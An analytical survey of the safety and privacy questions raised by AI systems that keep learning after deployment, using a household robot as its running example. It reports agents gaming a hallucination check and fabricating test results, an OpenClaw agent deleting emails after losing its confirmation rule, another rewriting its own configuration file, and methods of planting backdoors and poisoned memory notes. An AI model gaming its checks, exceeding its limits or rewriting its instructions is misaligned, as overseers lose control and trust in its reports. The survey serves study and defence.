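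For a research laboratory, $138 a day is trivial, so the price of a single learner is no reason to forecast that such systems are decades away. Searching for good starting rules would cost far more. One year of learning costs about $50,000, so a million simulated lives of that length would cost $50 billion, not counting the simulator. If each learner processed one image a second, the total would fall to $2 billion. Using a network with a thousand times fewer weights would reduce that to $2 million, if so small a network could learn enough to make the search worthwhile. These figures support Dupoux and colleagues' call for much more efficient learners, and they show that the cost of the search could fall quickly if someone found one.

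### Whether AI can speed up the research

Such systems could arrive sooner than all these forecasts predict if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

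*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

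The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

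People also still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

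In one early example of AI changing another model directly, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain may have come from repairing how the small model gave its answers. The experiment still shows that an AI system can find useful changes to a network that people struggle to interpret. A separate question is whether research agents get better from one project to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes testing this by giving an agent a series of machine-learning problems and measuring how its earlier work affects later attempts.

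How far faster research shortens the wait depends on how much of the work it can reach. If a problem would take $T$ years at the old pace, and AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the new time is

$$T' = T\left[(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}\right] .$$

If a problem would take 20 years to solve without AI, and AI doubles the speed of half the work, solving it would take 15 years. Speeding up that half tenfold would reduce the time to 11 years, and no speed-up of that half alone could reduce it below 10. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the problem would take less than four years.

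Nearly every experiment on an assistant that learns from text runs on a computer, so $p$ could be high. For the household robot, people have to build durable hands, repair them and test whether the robot keeps a skill after months without practice. A good enough simulator would move much of that work onto computers, but none exists yet. Faster AI research is therefore a stronger reason to shorten forecasts for assistants than for robots. It also weakens any forecast of decades that assumes research will continue at its old speed. Dupoux and colleagues published their forecast of decades eight months before METR's report.

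Recent forecasts of this acceleration have mostly been too low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, after the report the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Mowshowitz considers some of these revisions excessive and advises people to also prepare for a 2029 in which "things look mostly normal". Even if Kokotajlo is right, the first systems to improve quickly would probably work with code and text, where they can test an idea in minutes, and a robot that learns from its own sensors would come later.

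## How a learning system's goals and behaviour can change

Customers who use a frozen language model get the same model that passed its maker's tests, but a household robot that kept learning would differ from the tested version within months. As scychan points out in the keynote, many of the methods that make AI systems behave well assume a single, unchanging base model.

The family welcomes some changes, such as the robot becoming gentler with the fridge door. The worry is behavioural drift, a gradual change in what the robot does or aims at that nobody chose.

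### When a safety judgement stops being valid

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended agents bring risks that fixed systems largely avoid. An agent that keeps producing new things will eventually produce something its designers didn't foresee. It has no fixed objective to check its behaviour against, and what it favours can change as it learns. Small early differences can also grow until nobody can reproduce a result or find its cause.

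They express part of this in a formula. Let $h(A)$ be the harm from an output $A$, and let $M_t$ stand for what an observer knows after watching until time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later output is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t] .$$

An output counts as acceptably safe if this is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon .$$

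For the household robot, harm could be the cost of what it breaks in a month, with a threshold of €5. In January, an inspector expects €2 of damage in February and €20 in June, when the robot will be able to reach the wine glasses. A certificate based on February's behaviour shouldn't cover June. Sheth and colleagues give a second condition of the same form for values, replacing harm with a measure of how far an output departs from what people want.

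The formula is weaker than the argument around it. Both estimates come from the January inspector, who already expects trouble in June and can refuse to certify the robot beyond May. The formula leaves out a more dangerous case, in which the inspector expects €2 of damage in June as well, but the robot breaks €200 worth of glass. The formula also applies to systems that never learn, since a frozen chatbot may get a harmless question today and a dangerous one tomorrow.

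Under the novelty condition for open-endedness described earlier, an observer that stops learning at time $t$ will always find some later outputs harder to predict. But those outputs don't have to be more harmful. A robot that arranged the cups in ever stranger patterns could satisfy the condition for years without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that values can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone, and the same is true of harm.

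### Whether the people watching can keep up

The other half of the definition, learnability, means that people who keep watching the robot predict its behaviour better than people who stopped in January. How predictable the robot is therefore depends on whether its overseers keep learning about it.

Learnability doesn't guarantee that observers will learn enough. A drop in their prediction error from 6 to 5.9 would satisfy the condition but be of little use to an inspector. Watching also takes time. If the robot picks up ten new behaviours a week, its makers will have a backlog of 104 after a year if they can examine eight a week, but none if they can examine twelve. Sheth and colleagues expect open-ended systems to produce new things faster than society can interpret them, which is plausible for software but less obvious for one robot in a flat.

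Today's testing resembles the observer who stops watching. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators treat AI systems as finished at release and so miss how their behaviour changes with experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes a similar point with an imaginary coding assistant for which training and use are a single process. Sheth and colleagues' argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on a single test before release, but a much weaker objection to continued supervision.

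How easily people can trace a behaviour to its cause also depends on how the system stores what it learns. The usual method is to change one thing and run the system again. Sheth and colleagues warn that in an open-ended system one change can alter everything that follows, so comparing the runs reveals little. But in the island experiment described earlier, the agent built fewer towers after researchers deleted a single note about throwing a rock. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its code changes, which people can review. A lesson stored in weights is harder to trace because it may be spread over millions of them, with no single entry to delete.

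### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off in which improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. They call it structural but don't derive it from their definitions. These aims often conflict, since a robot that waits for permission learns more slowly. But a tool that checked a new skill in a minute instead of an hour would let the robot learn more skills sooner, with no loss of safety. The trade-off is more convincing when developers already make full use of the best checks they have.

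Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and its public registry offered over 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures suggest the software grew faster than anyone could secure it. They don't show that fixing the flaws would have required fewer or less original add-on skills.

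In the same paper, Sheth and colleagues respond to opposing views. Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation without rules from above. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or freer one, and that groups can also amplify failures. Other researchers value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can invent attacks on a model, which helps developers remove the model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but add that the same kind of search can produce failures that nobody has tested for.

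Sceptics also doubt that anyone can constrain such systems without removing what makes them useful, and some fear that caution will delay valuable applications. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis rather than broad limits on development. This answers the fear of delay but hardly addresses the doubt about constraints. If no constraint worked, the analysis would be useful mainly as a reason not to release the system.

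### Internal rewards that lead to the wrong goal

An intrinsic reward can change what a robot pursues even if nobody alters the reward. Dupoux and colleagues compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but their everyday behaviour follows substitutes for that goal, such as play and exploration. These substitutes can fail when they no longer suit the animal's surroundings, with results that include addiction and self-harm. Dupoux and colleagues call the equivalent risk in machines "alignment hacking".

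A robot with a novelty reward could run into this problem as soon as it opened a new cupboard. Say that it earns 1 point for fetching a cup, which takes a minute. It also gets an intrinsic reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th time it drops a particular object, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.2, and a drop takes five seconds. In the maker's laboratory there are two plastic cups, and the robot has dropped each of them 100 times. Twelve more drops would earn it about

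$$12 \times 0.2 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.24 \text{ points a minute},$$

so it fetches cups, and the maker concludes that the reward works. At home it learns to open a cupboard with 40 unfamiliar plates. Dropping each one for the first time earns

$$12 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 2.4 \text{ points a minute}.$$

The robot could break them all in three minutes and twenty seconds. It has gained an ability that means the unwanted behaviour now earns more reward than the wanted behaviour. The reward formula is the same as in the laboratory, and the robot hasn't forgotten anything.

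A penalty for breakages would fix this case if the maker had thought to include one. A company that monitors its system can also correct the reward later, as Cursor did when its coding model found ways to avoid bad scores. But in the architecture Dupoux and colleagues propose, the controller's rules stay fixed for the system's lifetime. They concede that greater autonomy makes it harder to keep a system to its intended objectives, and that people may need a way to inspect or override the controller.

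### Byrnes's argument about new options

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) develops the comparison with evolved drives into a broader argument about autonomous learning. He thinks unlimited progress requires a learner to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data.

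A learner that does all three keeps discovering actions that weren't available during its training. Its abilities should survive this, because it can correct factual mistakes by seeing the results of its actions. For example, if a robot misjudges the weight of a pan, the pan slips. These results don't correct the robot's values in the same way. If it came to prefer the sound of breaking plates to keeping them intact, it could still predict perfectly what happens to plates.

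To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to pass on their genes. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, a liking for sweet food, and a taste for novelty so that they explore their surroundings. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games indoors and taking hormonal contraceptives. Their brains are much the same as before and no outsider has retrained them, but they have invented options that Ev never tested.

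Byrnes calls the arrival of this kind of learning in AI a "sharp left turn", though he expects it to take longer than a single training run. He thinks tests before release can't give high confidence, because a learner's goals may change over years much as a person's do. Supervision during use could make a bigger difference, he says, since Ev, in his evolution analogy, was away for the whole 100,000 years and so supervised nothing.

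### Replies to Byrnes

Some of the best objections concern the analogy itself. Quintin Pope had already argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. When a generation of animals dies, nearly everything its members learned is lost. Humans began passing on their ideas, and their abilities grew rapidly. Language models already take in human ideas in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect another such jump. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model, which is why he replaced it with a designer who writes down rewards as a programmer would. But he thinks Pope accounts only for receiving ideas and overlooks the other two ingredients, judging ideas and building on the good ones.

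Byrnes also describes an argument by Beren Millidge and Pope that good values may extend further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to future inventions, and ask a person when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts that this would work if the AI's wish to be helpful were robust, but he questions whether that wish would survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world.

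Even Ev's result may not be so bad. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that people haven't died out and that they still have children, though fewer than they could. Byrnes replies that whether Ev would be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted; the story establishes only that she would be surprised.

Readers raised two further objections in the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse*. One is that language models learn about human wishes in far more detail than a few drives could convey, and that they improve gradually, so developers can correct each version before building the next. The other is that goals expressed as concepts carry over to new situations better than goals tied to simple sensations. For example, a person who values health can refuse a new kind of sweet even though it tastes sugary. Byrnes answers that observing today's models can't settle the dispute, because they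 don't yet learn in the way he describes. His answer weakens the optimists' evidence, but it also means that his own prediction is untested.

These objections are stronger for language models than for a machine that learns from raw sensors. People could tell a robot built on a language model, in words, to leave the plates alone. A robot that started with only a camera, a microphone and a few rewards would at first have no concept of property or damage, which would make it much closer to Ev's design. Gradual improvement is also less reassuring if a robot changes between one version and the next.

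Such learning may not require new weights, either. In January 2025, Byrnes thought a model could accumulate far less within its context than through changes to its weights. A reply to his later post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that language models could plausibly learn continually within long contexts. If so, the transition could begin in systems whose weights never change.

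### What training experiments have found

There is direct evidence that further training can damage safe behaviour. In an ordinary language model, safety training comes near the end, so little training follows that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage" and points out that continual learning removes it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of language models and agents before and after self-training, in which a system learns from data or exercises that it generates. With self-generated data, safety fell in every model the researchers tested. They also measured safety during self-training and found that the losses accumulated from step to step. They call this "misevolution".

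Losses too small to notice in one round can add up. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and loses a hundredth of its remaining refusals in each round, it will still refuse 98% after the first round, and a modest test could easily miss the difference. After 50 rounds it will refuse about 60%. At one update every five hours, the fastest schedule described earlier, 50 rounds would take just over ten days.

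Training on harmless data from outside the model can also make it less safe. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about one in twenty to nearly one in three. Catastrophic forgetting probably explains part of this rise, with the model losing its earlier ability to refuse such requests.

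Training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were clearly misaligned, including claims that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no misaligned answers. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its code.

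This result, known as emergent misalignment, is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict drift from the subject of the training data. The researchers chose their examples to have a flaw, and a robot's ordinary day may contain nothing comparable. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that the effect has many unexpected triggers, and nobody would be selecting the robot's data. (Someone could also plant such data deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

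The post predicts that poor incentives will also cause drift, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The agent did what it was rewarded for, but it might also learn other things from being rewarded for concealment.

Goals might also change in two more speculative ways. An agent that thinks about its own objectives might revise them to make them more consistent, and goals might spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. Sheth and colleagues cite research that found behavioural drift on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. This finding makes the second route more plausible, but behaviour can spread between agents without any lasting change in their goals.

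Most of this evidence comes from language models trained on text, and much of it concerns refusals. Later learning can remove a safety behaviour, which is enough reason to distrust test results from before that learning. The evidence doesn't establish that a robot learning from its camera would develop new aims of its own.

### How an agent beat a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, failed in a different way. Its language model sometimes generated false reports of having run software tests, with made-up results. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault.

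To detect invented tool results, their program added special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. On each of three software tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented results and, once it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The highest possible average was 2.

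Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 by passing the check without fixing the fault. Another scored only 1.67 but had made some progress on the real problem. A program that selected the highest-scoring agent would have kept the wrong one. The check looks for markers, so an agent can pass by preventing them from appearing, even if the model keeps inventing results.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check's code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. The agents gamed the check more often when they could see its code. Hiding a check therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that agents won't game it. Across their experiments, the researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. However, they warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, self-improvement could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations.

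The household robot would have the same problem whenever it judged its own work. If a camera image of a closed door counts as success, the robot can succeed by shutting the cupboard properly or by pushing a chair against the door. A person would notice the chair on the first evening, but a robot that trains every night on what it counted as successes might be using the chair routinely by the end of the week.

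### Two reports from OpenClaw users

Sheth and colleagues support their argument with two reported incidents involving OpenClaw. They take the first from an article in The San Francisco Standard and the second from a post by CrewClaw, and they don't independently verify either incident.

In one incident, a user had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. The conversation grew too long for the agent's context, so the program compressed the older part and lost the instruction, without anyone having attacked the system. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

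If the report is accurate, the agent's task stayed the same and only a restriction was lost, so the incident is a better example of forgetting than of changing values. The same thing could happen to any assistant that summarises its own history, even if it isn't open-ended. A household robot's summary might keep "tidy the kitchen" but leave out "don't touch the medicine".

The second report comes closer to a change of values. An agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a configuration file that guides its behaviour. Its user noticed the drift two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues say that some OpenClaw add-ons now explicitly allow agents to change their settings, prompts and memory without asking. If an agent follows its current instructions when it writes new ones, small additions can add up to a large change in behaviour, even if each one looks reasonable.

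The first agent lost part of its working memory and the second edited a text file, but neither incident changed the model's weights. The second case is much easier to repair than drift in a network, because the user can read the added lines and restore an earlier copy of the file. A robot that had learned the same habits in its weights would leave no readable record of the changes, and restoring older weights would also erase everything useful it had learned since.

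## Manipulated data and private information in unfiltered inputs

A learning system can drift on its own, but people can also push it in a harmful direction on purpose. Olmo 3 filtered web pages for quality, and the filter also kept out some of what strangers might have planted. A household robot that learns from whatever it records has no such filter. A guest, a plumber, a child or a television advert can affect what it learns through its camera or microphone, without touching its software.

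### How long a deception lasts

Suppose someone tapes a photograph of an open cupboard to the cupboard's closed door, and a robot reaches for a cup and hits the photograph. How much this matters depends on what the robot stores.

| What the photograph changes | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the robot sees at that moment | Until someone removes the photograph | Take it down |
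| A note in external memory, such as "this cupboard stays open" | Until someone deletes the note | Find it, and any later notes that relied on it |
| The weights | Through restarts, possibly for years | Restore an older copy and lose all later learning, or retrain |

Data poisoning means planting data so that a system trained on it learns something harmful. A photograph put up briefly to deceive a robot becomes poisoning if the robot trains while the photograph is up. StreamMAE, for example, trains on each frame about 500 times before discarding it. A false note can also change the model's weights if the robot trains on its notes at night.

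The usual historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and expected to improve through conversation. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but didn't explain how it worked. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that users could make Tay repeat a message by tweeting "repeat after me", which involves no learning. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own. These accounts don't establish whether its weights changed. Tay is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public system, but weak evidence about what such a system learns from them.

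### How few planted documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents introduced a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In these experiments, the behaviour was producing gibberish, which is harmless.

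Planting 250 documents was enough to poison models of every size, but planting 100 was not. If clean text diluted the planted text, the largest model should have needed over 20 times as many planted documents as the smallest, because it read over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of what the largest model read. The team measured success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents.

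The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. The planted examples taught a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues studied only a few narrow behaviours, and more complex ones may need more planted data. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

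The weakening could help protect a robot that never stops learning, because the forgetting that erodes its useful skills could also erode a planted one, unless somebody in the home keeps renewing it. However, when each batch contained many planted examples, the model took more of them to learn the planted behavior, perhaps because learning it depends on the number of successive updates that include planted data. A picture left in front of a camera would be in many successive updates. That might make poisoning easier on a stream than on shuffled text, but these experiments used no video.

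### False entries in an agent's memory

Planting a note in an agent's memory takes much less effort than changing its weights, because a single conversation may be enough. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,227 cases in which an agent saves false or malicious content and later faces a task where it matters. Without the planted content, the models gave the right response 91% to 97% of the time. With it and no defence, they did what the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. The researchers designed and checked the cases for this purpose, so the figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

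A common defence checks each note before saving it. This worked fairly well against a single, openly harmful note, but often failed when the harm was split across several notes. Suppose the robot saves "there is a second bin in the hall" on Monday and "the second bin is the wicker one" on Thursday. Each note looks harmless, but together they lead the robot to treat the wicker laundry basket as a bin. The defence also often failed against notes that take effect only on a particular occasion, such as an instruction to leave the front door unlocked on birthdays.

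Gao and colleagues trace such effects by deleting notes and comparing the responses. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the response when they delete note $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when they delete notes $i$ and $j$ together. The interaction between the two is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij} .$$

The robot puts rubbish in the laundry only if it has both notes, so deleting either one or both fully corrects its behaviour. With a full correction counted as 1, the interaction is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If each note had separately caused half of the problem, the interaction would be $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. A high value means the harm depends on the combination, which a program that checks notes one at a time can easily miss.

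Some attacks look less effective once an agent has real experience. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tried to make an agent for health records confuse one patient with another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small version of Llama. After the researchers added six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%. The agent retrieves only the few records most similar to a question, so the true records displaced the false ones. The researchers tested only one pair of patients. If the finding holds more widely, a household robot would be fairly safe from false claims about a kettle it uses every day, but more exposed to false claims about a new appliance.

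Many earlier attacks also depended on unlikely conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that some require direct access to the agent or its memory, and that another has to store the same content hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent. Still, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes more freely improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Storing less would therefore make a robot harder to poison but also limit what it learns.

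### Learning from the behaviour it causes

Misleading data can arise even if nobody plants any. Suppose a family drinks tea and coffee equally often, but after a few days the robot's model puts the chance of tea at 52%. Before making a drink, the robot draws two predictions from the model. If both are tea, it brings tea, and if both are coffee, it brings coffee. If they differ, it does nothing. People drink whatever it brings, and each night it retrains on what they drank. If the share of tea is $p$ on one day, on the next it will be

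$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} .$$

The share rises from 52% to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and 99%, and within a week the robot has practically stopped making coffee. Requiring two predictions to agree caused this growth, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. Every record the robot trained on is accurate, because people did drink the tea, so a check for false data would find nothing wrong.

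The robot could instead ask the family whenever the predictions differ. If people then choose each drink half the time, the new share is

$$p' = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p ,$$

so it stays at 52%. The robot would have to ask about every second drink, which most families would soon find annoying. Training only on the answers to its questions would bring the estimate back to 50%, because only those answers are independent of what the robot already believed.

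The same thing can happen when a system trains directly on its own outputs, such as captions it has generated for its recordings. If it is slightly biased toward one wrong name for an object and keeps only its highest-confidence captions, the error can grow.

### Defences and the human work they restore

A useful first step is to record the time and sensor for each piece of data and, for speech, the speaker. If the family discovers on Friday that a guest taught the robot something harmful on Tuesday, they can delete the notes from that visit and restore Monday's weights, losing several days of learning rather than several months. This requires almost no human selection of data until something goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent the robot from learning something harmful in the first place.

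Weighting sources by trust can prevent some harm. Suppose the robot gives each statement from the family a weight of 1 and each one from the television a weight of 0.1. If the family mentions the right rubbish collection day three times and an advert gives the wrong one 40 times, the advert still outweighs the family by 4 to 3. Counting each source only once fixes this, because the family then outweighs the advert by 1 to 0.1. But a low weight can make the robot ignore a stranger's correct warning that the pan is on fire. Setting a cutoff is also hard. Sunil and colleagues found that theirs could reject every new record or let subtle attacks through. People have to decide in advance which sources deserve trust, though they don't have to check each item.

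Another option is to delay learning until someone has checked the data. The robot's camera records about 2.16 million images a day, and a person looking at one a second would need 25 days to see them all. A random sample is cheaper but finds little. If 250 of the images are planted, a sample of 1,000 includes at least one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{2{,}160{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.11 .$$

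To raise this to 95%, someone would have to look at about 26,000 images, which takes more than seven hours, and would also have to recognise the planted one. The number 250 comes from text and is only illustrative here. If people do the checking, delay therefore restores more human selection than the other defences. If a program does it, the robot is exposed to whatever that program misses. In either case, the delay prevents the robot from using in the afternoon what it learned about the cupboard that morning.

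Comparing sensors requires hardly any human selection beyond setting how much disagreement to allow. Touch would expose the photograph of the open cupboard, but the check might miss a false statement about what the laundry basket is for, since no sensor measures purpose. The check can also discard accurate readings that the robot needs to learn from, such as when the camera shows a clear path through a closed glass door and the hand meets a hard surface.

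These defences work best in combination. In a home, it seems reasonable to let the robot adjust its grip straight away, because it can quickly check the result by touch, but to hold back what it learns from strangers' speech. However, tracing a bad lesson to a speaker requires a detailed log of who visited and what they said.

### Cameras that also record other people

Smart glasses already raise this problem on a large scale. According to Jacobs in *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings*, the "live AI" mode of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses keeps the camera and microphone on for a whole session and uploads the data. Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026) adds that Meta may keep voice recordings for up to a year to improve its AI, and that users can prevent this only by deleting them manually.

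In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses for AI training. One contractor told them, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (Fortune, 2026). Fox News' *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns grow* reports that software was supposed to blur faces but that workers said it sometimes failed. Meta says recordings stay on the user's device unless the user shares them, and that it filters what contractors see.

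Kenya's data protection regulator opened an investigation in March, according to *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Over Privacy* (Ngugi, 2026). Meta has since confirmed that it ended its contract with the Kenyan firm, IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors* reports. In the United States, lawyers extended an existing lawsuit in August to people the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) notes that Meta disputes the claims, which nobody has proved in court.

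A robot that learned on its own would need fewer human labellers, and if it did all its learning on board, nobody outside the home would have to see the footage. Current home robots don't work like that. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for remote operators to see through the robot's cameras, with the owner's permission, and guide it through tasks it couldn't yet do.

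Other companies pay people to wear cameras. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times described workers at a data firm in southern India who wore cameras on their foreheads while folding towels, to provide training data for robots. This is easier to defend than filming strangers, since the workers know about the camera and few other people walk into view. But an employee who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

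### Consent from bystanders and children

A bystander can object only after noticing the camera. Meta's glasses have a small light that signals recording, but in a survey by the German organisation HateAid, 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise it, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites this survey and quotes the privacy lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli, who points out that a person who does notice would still have to walk up to the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. Two US senators have also raised with Meta the concern that owners may be able to opt out of AI training while bystanders have no comparable choice (Fox Rothschild, *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?*, 2026).

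A visitor can notice a robot in the hall much more easily than a pair of camera glasses, but can't tell whether the robot is just avoiding the furniture or also learning from the conversation. A light could show when the robot is training, but it would always be on if the robot learned continuously.

Children are a harder case because a five-year-old who comes to play can't give meaningful consent, and the child's parents may not know about the robot. AGI's *Occhiali smart che filmano di nascosto, l’Ue chiede luci e suoni* (2026) reports that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considers children especially exposed to these risks. Norway has temporarily banned smart glasses in places such as playgrounds, schools and hospitals, according to Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses*.

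The infant-video collections described earlier show that researchers can record children more carefully. Parents agree to take part, decide when to put the camera on their child, and can ask for recordings to be withheld. The researchers share SAYCam and BabyView through Databrary, a research video library open only to approved users whose institutions have signed an agreement. Even these precautions don't fully cover visitors, such as a neighbour who walks into the room. They also depend on people deciding what to record and who may see it, and a robot that records all day would remove much of that control.

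### What data protection law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but AI companies often rely on another, called legitimate interest. To use it, a company must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the company must show case by case that it meets these conditions.

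The European Data Protection Board applied these rules to smart glasses in October 2026. It considers valid consent from bystanders hard to obtain, and consent given after the recording doesn't count. It also thinks AI training would be particularly hard to justify as a legitimate interest, because bystanders wouldn't reasonably expect it. The law exempts purely personal use, but A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026) stresses that this doesn't exempt the manufacturer or the AI provider. By the same reasoning, a company that trained its next model on a home robot's footage of a family's kitchen would not be exempt, even though the family might be.

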